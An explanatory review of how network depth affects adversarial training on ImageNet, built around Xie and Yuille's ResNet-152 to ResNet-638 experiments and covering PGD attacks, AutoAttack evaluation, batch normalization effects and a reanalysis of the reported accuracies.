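# How much network depth adversarial training needs on ImageNet

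## Adversarial training and how network depth is measured

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adversarial training gains more from added layers than standard training does. Xie and Yuille (2019) reported in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that robustness was still rising at 638 layers, while accuracy under standard training had almost stopped rising after 200.

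An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates such inputs during training and trains the network to label them correctly. Standard training uses only the original images. This section explains what adversarial training minimizes, what "robust" means in a results table, and what changes when a network gets deeper.

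### The objective and the attack

Most later work uses the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Standard training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x with labels y. Adversarial training puts a maximization inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

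Here S is the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may use. In the ImageNet experiments relevant to depth, S is a box, so each pixel value may move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation budget. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε = 16 allows a change of about 6% of the full range, and ε = 4 about 1.6%.

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one small step:

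$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. PGD-N takes N such steps. A single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and much weaker attack. After PGD finishes, training updates the weights using the loss gradient at the perturbed image.

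This last step needs justification because the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies it when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, but neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They also found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

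The update above is untargeted. It raises the loss on the true label, and any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack picks a wrong class and lowers the loss for that class, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus and the target replaces y. Xie and Yuille used targeted PGD in both training and testing, with ε = 16 and a target drawn at random from ImageNet's thousand classes. A random target will often be far from the true class, such as a lakeside for an image of a dog. Robust networks should therefore score higher under this attack than under an untargeted one with the same budget, so robust accuracies from the two settings shouldn't be ranked together.

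Studies of adversarial training commonly report clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a named attack perturbs the images within a given budget.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

The objective is defined by the worst perturbation in the box, but an attack may find a less harmful one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and the bound is looser when the attack is weak.

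The looseness can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and it scored 56.2% under PGD-10 but 20.9% under PGD-2000. The same architecture trained only on adversarial images scored 52.5% under PGD-10 and 39.2% under PGD-2000. Mixed training was therefore 3.7 points better under the 10-step attack but 18.3 points worse under the 2000-step attack.

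More steps don't always help, though. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called the number of iterations a misleading guide to an attack's strength, because with a fixed step size the loss levels off early. They also identified a failure in the loss function that PGD normally uses. Write z for the network's raw class scores and p for the probabilities it derives from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

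$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If p for the true class rounds to 1, every term in the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction, so a network can look robust only because its scores are large.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The other two attacks are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which queries the network up to 5,000 times without using them. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more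 than 50 published classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

The 638-layer result was evaluated with PGD-2000, a few months before AutoAttack appeared. ImageNet evaluations have since moved to other settings. For instance, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, ran AutoAttack at ε = 4 on 5,000 validation images. Their best large model reached 56.3%, which can't be compared directly with a figure in the forties at ε = 16 under random targets.

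### ImageNet and the price of an experiment

ImageNet became the common benchmark for image classification through an annual competition that began in 2010, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The version researchers normally use has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers developed adversarial training on much smaller datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes.

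The size matters because each weight update in adversarial training includes an inner loop of PGD steps. A standard weight update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds another of each to compute the gradient with respect to the image. With a 30-step attack, a weight update therefore takes about 31 forward and 31 backward passes, and a training run takes roughly 31 times as much computation as usual.

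*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) was the first paper to scale multi-step PGD training to ImageNet, and one model took about six days on 53 machines. Later that year, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used 128 Nvidia V100 processors and a 30-step attack. Training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer network and 52 hours for a 152-layer network, or about 4,900 and 6,700 processor-hours. Some recent recipes need far less computation per update (Singh and colleagues train with two attack steps), but training a series of very deep networks with 30 steps each still takes a lot of computation, which is probably one reason so few exist.

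### Residual blocks, stages and the layer count

Simply adding layers stopped improving accuracy well before networks reached 100 layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and the deeper one had the higher error, 28.5% against 27.9%. Its training error was also higher, so overfitting wasn't the cause. A solution at least as good as the shallower network's must exist, because the extra layers could in principle copy their input, but the optimizer failed to find it.

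Their residual block makes copying easy. It computes

$$y = F(x, \{W_i\}) + x$$

where F is a short stack of layers with weights W_i, and the added x travels along a shortcut around them. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, the weights only have to shrink towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one, 25.0% error against 27.9%.

The deeper residual networks, or ResNets, use a bottleneck block of three convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution cuts the number of channels to a quarter, a 3 × 3 convolution works at that reduced width, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores the original number. The blocks are grouped into four stages, and the image resolution halves and the width doubles from each stage to the next.

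| Stage | Resolution | Bottleneck width | Blocks in ResNet-50 | Blocks in ResNet-101 | Blocks in ResNet-152 | Weights in one added block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.07 million |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.28 million |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 6 | 23 | 36 | 1.11 million |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.46 million |
| All | | | 16 | 33 | 50 | |

The number in a ResNet's name counts weighted layers. Every bottleneck block supplies three. One convolution before the first stage and one fully connected layer at the end add two more, so

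$$\text{layers} = 3 \times \text{blocks} + 2$$

By convention, a ResNet's depth excludes the few extra convolutions on shortcuts where the width changes. ResNet-152 has 50 blocks, since 3 × 50 + 2 = 152, and ResNet-638 has 212, since 3 × 212 + 2 = 638.

Adding a block also adds weights. For bottleneck width c, the three convolutions have 4c², 9c² and 4c² weights, or 17c² in all, which gives the last column of the table. The parameter count depends heavily on where the new blocks go, because a block in the last stage has 64 times as many weights as one in the first.

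Unlike the number of weights, the computation that a block adds is the same in every stage, about 0.22 billion multiply-adds. Each weight is used in one multiplication per image position, and as c² quadruples from one stage to the next, the number of positions falls to a quarter. This agrees with the totals that He and colleagues gave, which rise from 7.6 billion for ResNet-101 to 11.3 billion for ResNet-152, which has 17 more blocks. If the widths stay the same, the 162 extra blocks of ResNet-638 bring one forward pass to about 47 billion multiply-adds, four times as many as ResNet-152 needs. If all 162 go into the third stage, they add about 180 million weights to the roughly 60 million in ResNet-152.

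So a ResNet that is deeper in this sense is also larger and needs more compute, and a gain in accuracy could come from the depth, the size or the compute. An experiment that only adds blocks can't separate these effects.

In standard training, the gains from adding depth were already shrinking in 2015. The 17 blocks that ResNet-101 adds to ResNet-50 cut the ImageNet error from 22.85% to 21.75%, but the next 17, in ResNet-152, cut it only to 21.43%. On CIFAR-10, Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer ResNet that had a higher test error than their 110-layer one, 7.9% against 6.4%, although both fitted the training images about equally well. They attributed the difference to overfitting on a small dataset.

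### Batch normalization

Every convolution in these ResNets feeds into a batch normalization layer, the invention of Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*. Training works on a small batch of images at a time. For each channel, the layer takes the mean μ and variance σ² of the channel's values over all images and positions in the batch B, and computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\kappa}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

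Here μ and σ² are the batch statistics, and κ is a tiny constant that only prevents division by zero. The scale γ and shift β are the affine parameters, which the network learns along with its other weights. They let the layer undo the normalization if that is useful.

During training, a network's output for one photograph depends on the other photographs in its batch. At test time there may be only one image, so the layer switches to running statistics, which are averages of the means and variances stored during training. This makes the layer a fixed linear function of its input.

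This works well when all the images in a batch come from the same distribution and the running statistics end up close to the batch statistics. Xie and Yuille found that either condition may not hold in adversarial training, and their depth experiment adjusts for the second.

### What was known about size before 2019

The idea that robustness takes a larger network predates the 638-layer result. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio provided the first evidence for it on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network with a different design from ResNet, on batches of half clean and half adversarial images. They made each adversarial image by changing a clean one in a single step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

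Kurakin and colleagues tried a deeper model, with two additional Inception blocks, and concluded that deeper models benefit more from adversarial training. This looks like an early version of the depth claim, but their results give it mixed support. After adversarial training, the deeper model's accuracy under the one-step attack was higher than the original's by between 0.5 points (at ε = 16) and 1.9 points (at ε = 2), while clean accuracy under standard training rose by only 0.3 points. With standard training, however, the same two blocks raised accuracy under the attack by 2.1 to 2.8 points, more than they did with adversarial training. This comparison is hard to interpret because the adversarially trained networks were already within a few points of their clean accuracy and so had less room to improve. Kurakin and colleagues also noted that the added depth had changed many aspects of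 the architecture.

A cleaner test kept depth fixed and varied width by multiplying the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Robustness was measured as the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy, because clean accuracy also rose with width. Under one-step attacks, the ratio for adversarially trained networks rose throughout the range and came close to 1 at double width. Under iterative attacks, the ratio did not always rise with width, and it was not close to 1 for any network.

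Adversarial training gave little protection against iterative attacks. At ε = 16, an iterative attack towards the least likely class left the adversarially trained network with 1.5% accuracy, against 0.7% for the standard one. Larger networks were therefore mostly gaining resistance to single-step attacks, which an attacker willing to run a few more steps would not use. Training on iterative attacks did not help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that much larger models might be needed for it to work.

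Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work on the small datasets and suggested why it should need capacity. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points and still cut through the boxes of radius ε around them. A robust classifier's boundary has to go around every box, which makes it more complicated.

Their experiments also varied width. On MNIST, they started from a small network with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled the filters and the fully connected units. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class, even though standard training on the same architecture produced an accurate classifier. This is good evidence that adversarial training needs a minimum capacity, at least on MNIST with a very large perturbation budget of ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale (about 77 on a 0 to 255 scale).

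On CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times as wide, at ε = 8. After PGD training, the narrow network's loss on its own adversarial training examples was 1.11, while the wide network fit its own almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.02. The extra width improved robustness on test images only a little. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 43.7% to 45.8%, a gain of 2.1 points, compared with a 2.5-point gain in clean accuracy when the networks were trained normally. The clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network improved more, from 79.4% to 87.3%.

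Before 2019, the argument for more capacity in adversarial training was based mainly on wider networks. The only ImageNet comparison that varied depth added two blocks, but it also changed other things and used an attack that researchers no longer accept as a test of robustness.

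## The controlled depth experiment, from ResNet-152 to ResNet-638

Almost all the evidence about adversarial training at several hundred layers on ImageNet comes from one series of five networks trained by Xie and Yuille. They used the same recipe for ResNets of 152, 200, 338, 518 and 638 layers, and robust accuracy rose at every step, from 42.2% to 46.7%. The rise looks reliable, but its cause is less clear because the deeper networks were also larger and used more computation. The contrast with standard training also depends a good deal on the measure used.

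Xie and Yuille began studying depth because of their earlier experiments on batch normalization, which suggested that a 152-layer network can't learn one representation that serves both clean and adversarial images. They suspected that the network was underfitting, meaning that it was too small to fit even its training data, so they built larger networks by adding residual blocks.

### One recipe for five networks

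The networks trained only on adversarial images. The training attack took 30 PGD steps of size 1 towards a random target class, and could change each pixel by at most ε = 16. This gives each pixel a range 32 units wide, which 30 steps are almost enough to cross. The attack started from the clean image one time in five, and otherwise from a random point within the allowed range.

Training lasted 110 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 4,096 images, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epochs 35, 70 and 95. For the last ten epochs, the batch normalization layers used running statistics instead of batch statistics, which had raised robust accuracy by 3.0 points at 152 layers. The test attack had the same budget, step size and random choice of target as the training attack, but it took 2,000 steps and always started from a random point.

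This design avoids a common problem in comparing networks from different papers, where the attack, schedule and data all vary along with the architecture. But the same recipe may not suit every depth equally well. A learning rate that works for 50 blocks may be a poor choice for 212, and Xie and Yuille reported no tuning for individual depths.

| Layers | Blocks | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | PGD-500 (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
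|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 50 | 11 | 62.1 | 52.4 | 50.3 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 66 | 15 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 51.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| 338 | 112 | 25 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 53.2 | 46.6 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| 518 | 172 | 38 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 46.4 | 46.2 |
| 638 | 212 | 47 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 46.7 |

The accuracies are Xie and Yuille's. The block counts follow from the formula for a ResNet's layers, and the multiply-adds are estimates for one forward pass, assuming the added blocks have the usual widths. These estimates are consistent with Xie and Yuille's graph of the results, whose horizontal axis shows computation rather than depth and is marked from 10 to 50 billion operations.

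They gave two figures for the clean accuracy of ResNet-638. Their text has 68.7%, which they put 6.1 points above ResNet-152, while their table has 67.2%, which is 5.1 points above. The calculations below use the table because it lists all the networks and attacks together. Its figure also fits the trend better, since 68.7% would mean a gain of 2.0 points from 518 to 638 layers, after a gain of only 1.3 points over the previous, longer step.

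### What each doubling adds

ResNet-638 has 4.24 times as many blocks as ResNet-152, which is a little over two doublings. The average gain per doubling is

$$\frac{46.7-42.2}{\log_2(212/50)} = \frac{4.5}{2.08} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

A straight line fitted to all five networks has a slope of 2.0 points per doubling of depth, and every network is within half a point of the line.

The gain in robust accuracy per doubling of depth varied between steps: 4.0 points from 152 to 200 layers, 1.0 from 200 to 338, 2.6 from 338 to 518, and 1.7 from 518 to 638. This variation is weak evidence of a real pattern, because the steps are short. Going from 152 to 200 layers is only 0.4 of a doubling, so an error of half a point in either network's measured accuracy would change the 4.0 figure by more than a point.

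Under PGD-10, the gain per doubling of depth falls much more smoothly, from 3.5 points to 2.2, 1.9 and 1.7. The gains in clean accuracy are nearly the same, at 3.5, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.7 points. So the gain per doubling is probably shrinking, although more slowly than in standard training. The gain per added layer falls steeply. Under PGD-2000, the first 48 added layers raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, and the last 120 raised it by 0.5.

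If each doubling of depth kept adding two points, a ResNet would need between 1,800 and 2,000 layers to withstand the attack on half of the test images. If the gains keep shrinking, it would need more.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later tried to extrapolate from these networks. It proposes a formula in which error follows a power law whose slope can change at certain scales, called breaks. The paper fits the formula to Xie and Yuille's PGD-20 errors, using forward-pass computation as the measure of scale, and reports an accurate extrapolation. But the formula has three adjustable constants without a break and six with one, and there are only five networks to fit, so a good match is weak evidence about still deeper networks. The paper also adds no new training runs.

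### Whether longer attacks remove the gain

ResNet-638's advantage over ResNet-152 hardly changes as the attack gets more steps. It is 4.8 points under PGD-10, 4.5 under PGD-20, 4.8 under PGD-100, and 4.5 under both PGD-500 and PGD-2000. If the deeper network looked more robust only because its gradients were harder for an attack to follow, the advantage should shrink with more steps. In every column of the table, each deeper network does better than the one before it.

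All five networks lose between 10.0 and 10.9 points when the attack goes from 10 steps to 2,000, with no clear trend by depth. None of them loses more than 0.5 points between 500 steps and 2,000. For comparison, the 152-layer network that Xie and Yuille trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images lost 35 points between PGD-10 and PGD-2000.

The failure that Croce and Hein found in PGD's loss function is also less of a worry here than it might seem. They showed that the gradient vanishes when a network is almost certain of the true class, but their formula is for an untargeted attack. With a target class t, the gradient of the loss is

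$$\nabla_x L_t = (p_t - 1)\,\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{i\neq t} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the probability of the true class y is close to 1, this becomes approximately ∇z_y − ∇z_t. The attack can still use it to lower the score of the true class and raise the score of the target, so large scores alone wouldn't protect a deep network from the attack in Xie and Yuille's test.

Gradients can mislead an attack in other ways, and one random target per image is a mild test. Xie and Yuille reported only PGD results for the five networks, and AutoAttack would be a harder test. The true robust accuracies are probably lower than those in the table, perhaps by a lot. The ordering by depth is more likely to hold under a stronger attack, since the number of steps affects it so little, but that's a guess until somebody runs one.

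### How much of the gain is resistance to attack

From 152 to 638 layers, clean accuracy rose by 5.1 points and robust accuracy by 4.5. The attack lowered accuracy by about the same amount at both depths, 19.9 points at 152 layers and 20.5 at 638.

The ratio of robust to clean accuracy also shows this. It is roughly the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack, though a network can occasionally get an image right only after the perturbation. The ratio rose from 68.0% at 152 layers to 69.5% at 638. Had it stayed at 68.0%, the higher clean accuracy alone would have raised ResNet-638 to 45.7% under PGD-2000, accounting for 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained. By this estimate, about three quarters of the gain in robustness comes from classifying more clean images correctly.

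The gain still matters, because adversarial training can easily raise clean accuracy at the expense of robustness. Xie and Yuille also trained ResNet-152 with weaker attacks. With 5 steps of size 4 instead of 30 steps of size 1, clean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.9%, but robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 37.8%. Increasing the depth to ResNet-638 improved both measures, giving about the same clean accuracy as the 5-step network and robust accuracy 8.9 points higher.

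Training with 30 attack steps takes about five times as much computation as training with 5. In the same runs, the extra steps raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points at 152 layers but lowered clean accuracy by 4.8. Going from 152 to 638 layers takes about four times the computation, and it raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points and clean accuracy by 5.1. Once the training attack is reasonably strong, adding blocks looks like a decent use of computation, although Xie and Yuille didn't compare it with other ways to enlarge a network.

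### The contrast with standard training

The claim that adversarial training especially needs depth rests on comparing how accuracy changes with depth under adversarial and standard training. From 152 to 338 layers, robust accuracy under adversarial training rose by 2.4 points, while clean accuracy under standard training rose by only 0.5. Xie and Yuille described standard training as saturated beyond ResNet-200.

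But a point is harder to gain at 79% accuracy than at 42%. The standard ResNet-152 classified 78.9% of the test images correctly, which left 21.1 points of error to remove. Its adversarially trained counterpart had 57.8 points of robust error. As a share of the error that was there, the gains are

$$\frac{2.4}{57.8} \approx 4.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5}{21.1} \approx 2.4\%$$

and the contrast shrinks from nearly fivefold to less than twofold. It is also fragile, because the standard gain is so small. If the true figure were 0.4 points, the ratio would be 2.2, and if it were 0.6, the ratio would be 1.5.

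Neither scale is obviously right. A third is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, adversarial training gained about three times as much.

The same data allow a better comparison, between the clean accuracies of the two kinds of network. Both are measured on the same unperturbed images, so the test doesn't change with the training method.

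| Measure | 152 layers | 338 layers | Gain in points | Share of error removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 42.2% | 44.6% | 2.4 | 4.2% | 0.10 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 62.1% | 65.4% | 3.3 | 8.7% | 0.14 |
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 78.9% | 79.4% | 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.03 |

On clean images, added depth improved accuracy by almost seven times as many percentage points with adversarial training as with normal training. The relative reduction in error was between three and four times as large. These results support the depth claim more strongly than the robustness figures that Xie and Yuille put first, but they mentioned the gain in clean accuracy only in the last lines of their discussion of depth.

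Standard and adversarial training might follow a similar curve, with adversarial training further from its plateau. Standard training also gains a lot from depth while networks are shallow. In He and colleagues' results, going from 50 to 101 layers doubled the number of blocks and removed 4.8% of the error. In adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers removed 3.6% of the robust error per doubling, so it seems to be at a stage that standard training passes through before 101 layers. This is a fair reading of Xie and Yuille's remark that deep networks are "still shallow" for adversarial learning.

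The depth at which accuracy levels off under standard training probably also depends on the training recipe. A standard network trains on much the same photographs in every epoch, while an adversarially trained network trains on newly perturbed versions each time, which work somewhat like extra data. If overfitting held back the deeper standard networks, as He and colleagues thought it did their 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10, more varied training images might have let them benefit from the added layers. Xie and Yuille reported only one standard recipe, so their flat curve may partly reflect that recipe.

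Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They derived scaling laws for robustness and found that extra computation improves performance less in adversarial training than in standard training. They started from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the best robust accuracy had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years, largely through very large models.

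The two findings can both be true. Xie and Yuille began at 152 layers, where standard training on ImageNet had almost stopped improving with depth, so nearly any method that still improved would look good by comparison. A scaling law covers a range of budgets, including those where standard training improves quickly. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to conclude from the ImageNet result that adversarial training makes better use of computation in general.

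### How much could be noise

Xie and Yuille reported one run for each depth. Runs of the same recipe with different random seeds give slightly different networks, and we can't directly measure how much they differ without repeated runs.

An accuracy near 45%, measured on all 50,000 validation images, has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the sampling of images alone. That is small compared with a gain of 4.5 points, but not compared with the 0.5-point difference between 518 and 638 layers. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

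A set of runs with other batch sizes gives a rough idea of how easily the result moves. Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 with the same method and changed only the number of images per batch:

| Images per batch | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 62.6 | 42.0 |
| 1,024 | 63.1 | 43.1 |
| 2,048 | 62.7 | 43.3 |
| 4,096 | 62.1 | 42.2 |
| 8,192 | 61.8 | 41.9 |

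The run with 4,096 images per batch is the ResNet-152 of the depth series.

The robust accuracies span 1.4 points, about as much as the larger steps between neighbouring depths. With batches of 2,048, ResNet-152 comes within 0.5 points of the ResNet-200 in the depth series. Measured against this better ResNet-152, ResNet-638 gains 3.4 points instead of 4.5. The lower figure may understate the gain, since smaller batches might have helped ResNet-638 too, but Xie and Yuille reported no such run.

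The evidence for the overall trend is much stronger than the evidence for any single step. If depth made no difference, robustness would increase at every step across five runs only once in 120 tries, and the total gain is about three times the spread between batch sizes. The evidence that robustness was still rising at the greatest depths is weaker, because it depends on the half-point difference between ResNet-518 and ResNet-638.

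### Depth, size and computation rose together

Xie and Yuille used depth to add capacity and didn't claim that it works better than width. They wrote that they "simply instantiate the concept of larger networks by going deeper", and the conference version of their paper cites Mądry and colleagues' finding that wider networks are also more robust.

Computation grew about fourfold from ResNet-152 to ResNet-638. The growth in weights is less certain because Xie and Yuille didn't report which stages received the new blocks. ResNet-638 would have four times as many weights as ResNet-152 if all the new blocks were in the third stage, but less than twice as many if they were all in the second.

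Xie and Yuille did not train the natural control, a ResNet-152 with every layer twice as wide. Doubling the width quadruples both the weights and the computation, so this network would need about 45 billion multiply-adds, close to the 47 billion of ResNet-638. If it also reached 46.7%, the gain would be due to size, but if it stayed near 42%, the case for depth would be strong.

Training time also complicates the comparison, because every network trained for 110 epochs and ResNet-638 therefore used four times as much computation as ResNet-152. Training ResNet-152 for four times as long would show whether it had stopped too early. It might instead do worse because of overfitting, but either result would help explain the gain.

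### Whether the smaller networks were underfitting

Xie and Yuille's explanation is that adversarial images form a more complex distribution than clean images, and 152 layers are too few to fit it. They also cited theoretical work arguing that robust classifiers have to be more complex. In the conference version, they wrote more cautiously of "a possible underfitting phenomenon".

Test accuracy can't show that a network underfits, because underfitting means failing to fit the training data. The same test results could occur whether ResNet-152 classified 50% or 90% of its adversarial training images correctly. At 50%, most of its error would be a failure to fit, and a larger network would be the obvious remedy. At 90%, it would have fitted its training data well, and the deeper networks would be doing better on test images for some other reason, such as learning features that carry over more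 easily to new photographs.

Xie and Yuille reported neither accuracy nor loss on the training images for any of the five networks. This matters because a larger network can stop underfitting without becoming much more robust on new images, as happened when Mądry and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network.

Underfitting is still a plausible explanation for the ImageNet result. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and Xie and Yuille's perturbation budget was twice as large, so their networks had much harder training data to fit. ResNet-152's low clean accuracy, 62.1% against 78.9% under standard training, also suggests underfitting but doesn't prove it, because a conflict between clean and robust accuracy could cause a similar drop in a network of any size. Training accuracy at each depth would help a lot to settle the question, and recording it would have taken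 almost no extra work.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment beyond 152 layers. Training time is one likely reason. *Feature Denoising* reported 52 hours for a 152-layer network. If training time grows in proportion to computation, a single run of ResNet-638 would take about nine days on the same machines, or roughly 28,000 processor-hours.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues observed that research on adversarial training still centred on small models such as ResNet-50 and small, low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR-10. Xie was one of the paper's four authors.

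*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) is the closest thing to a check on these results, but its depths stop at ResNet-152, where the original series begins. It reports that going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 33.0% to 39.4% under ordinary adversarial training. That is 3.9 points per doubling of blocks, compared with an average of 2.2 between 152 and 638 layers, as one would expect if returns shrink with depth. The attack settings differ, so the two rates are only loosely comparable.

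The same paper shows how much the benefit of depth can depend on the rest of the training setup. It mainly proposes using a smooth activation function in place of the usual ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. With that change, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 added 3.7 points instead of 6.4. The smooth function alone had already raised ResNet-50 by 9.3 points, to 42.3%.

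## Batch normalization statistics and their bearing on the depth result

How a network handles batch normalization can affect its robustness as much as its depth does. When Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on batches that mixed clean and adversarial images, its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 20.9%. Training without the clean images raised this to 39.2%, and changing the normalization in the last ten epochs added another 3.0 points. Increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers added only 2.4 points.

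Xie and Yuille tried deeper networks because of the failure with mixed batches, but later work has undermined their explanation of that failure. All five networks in the depth series were trained with the change in the last ten epochs, so that change alone can't explain why the deeper ones did better.

### Clean images in the training batch

Mixed training gives equal weight to the loss on an image and the loss on its adversarial version:

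$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Xie and Yuille started from this loss and removed the clean images a fifth at a time, leaving the adversarial images in each batch unchanged. Every run used ResNet-152, ε = 16 and a 30-step training attack.

| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | PGD-500 (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
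| 100% | 78.0 | 56.2 | 53.0 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 77.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 20.3 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 54.6 | 52.1 | 40.3 | 23.5 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 73.9 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 40.2 | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 68.0 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 40.6 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| None | 62.3 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 39.2 |

As clean images are removed, robustness falls to 15.3% with 60% of them left, then rises, and removing the final fifth adds 7.1 points. With only one run per setting, the dip may be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be explained that way.

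It is probably also an underestimate, because accuracy with all the clean images present was still falling at the end of the test. It fell by 5.7 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, compared with 0.4 points when there were no clean images.

Mixed training also depended much more on the strength of the training attack. Cutting that attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered the accuracy of the network trained only on adversarial images by 3.3 points under PGD-2000. The same cut took the mixed network from 20.9% to zero, although it still scored 41.5% under PGD-10. Adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the class scores of a clean image and its adversarial version, hardly helped, reaching 23.0% with the 30-step attack and 0.3% with the 5-step one.

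### Two domains and two sets of normalization layers

Xie and Yuille's explanation was that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, meaning distributions whose features have different statistics. Earlier work had found that adversarial images produce noisier feature maps, and that a classifier can learn to tell them from clean ones. If so, a batch normalization layer that receives both kinds has a problem. Suppose half the values in a channel have mean μ_c and variance σ_c² and the other half have μ_a and σ_a². The layer then computes

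$$\mu = \frac{\mu_c+\mu_a}{2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}{4}$$

which centres neither half and, when the means are far apart, shrinks both.

Mixture BN keeps two copies of every batch normalization layer, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, while the convolutions serve both. Using the clean copy at test time, the network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than with standard training. Using the adversarial copy, it classified 38.3% correctly under PGD-2000, nearly as many as a network trained without clean images. But nobody can know at test time whether an image has been attacked, so a user has to choose one copy and give up most of the other's advantage.

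The other test replaced batch normalization with group normalization, which divides the channels of a single image into groups and normalizes within each group, so no image affects the normalization of another. Mixed training then reached 39.0% accuracy under PGD-2000 and 67.5% on clean images without a second set of normalization layers. The clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with training on adversarial images alone.

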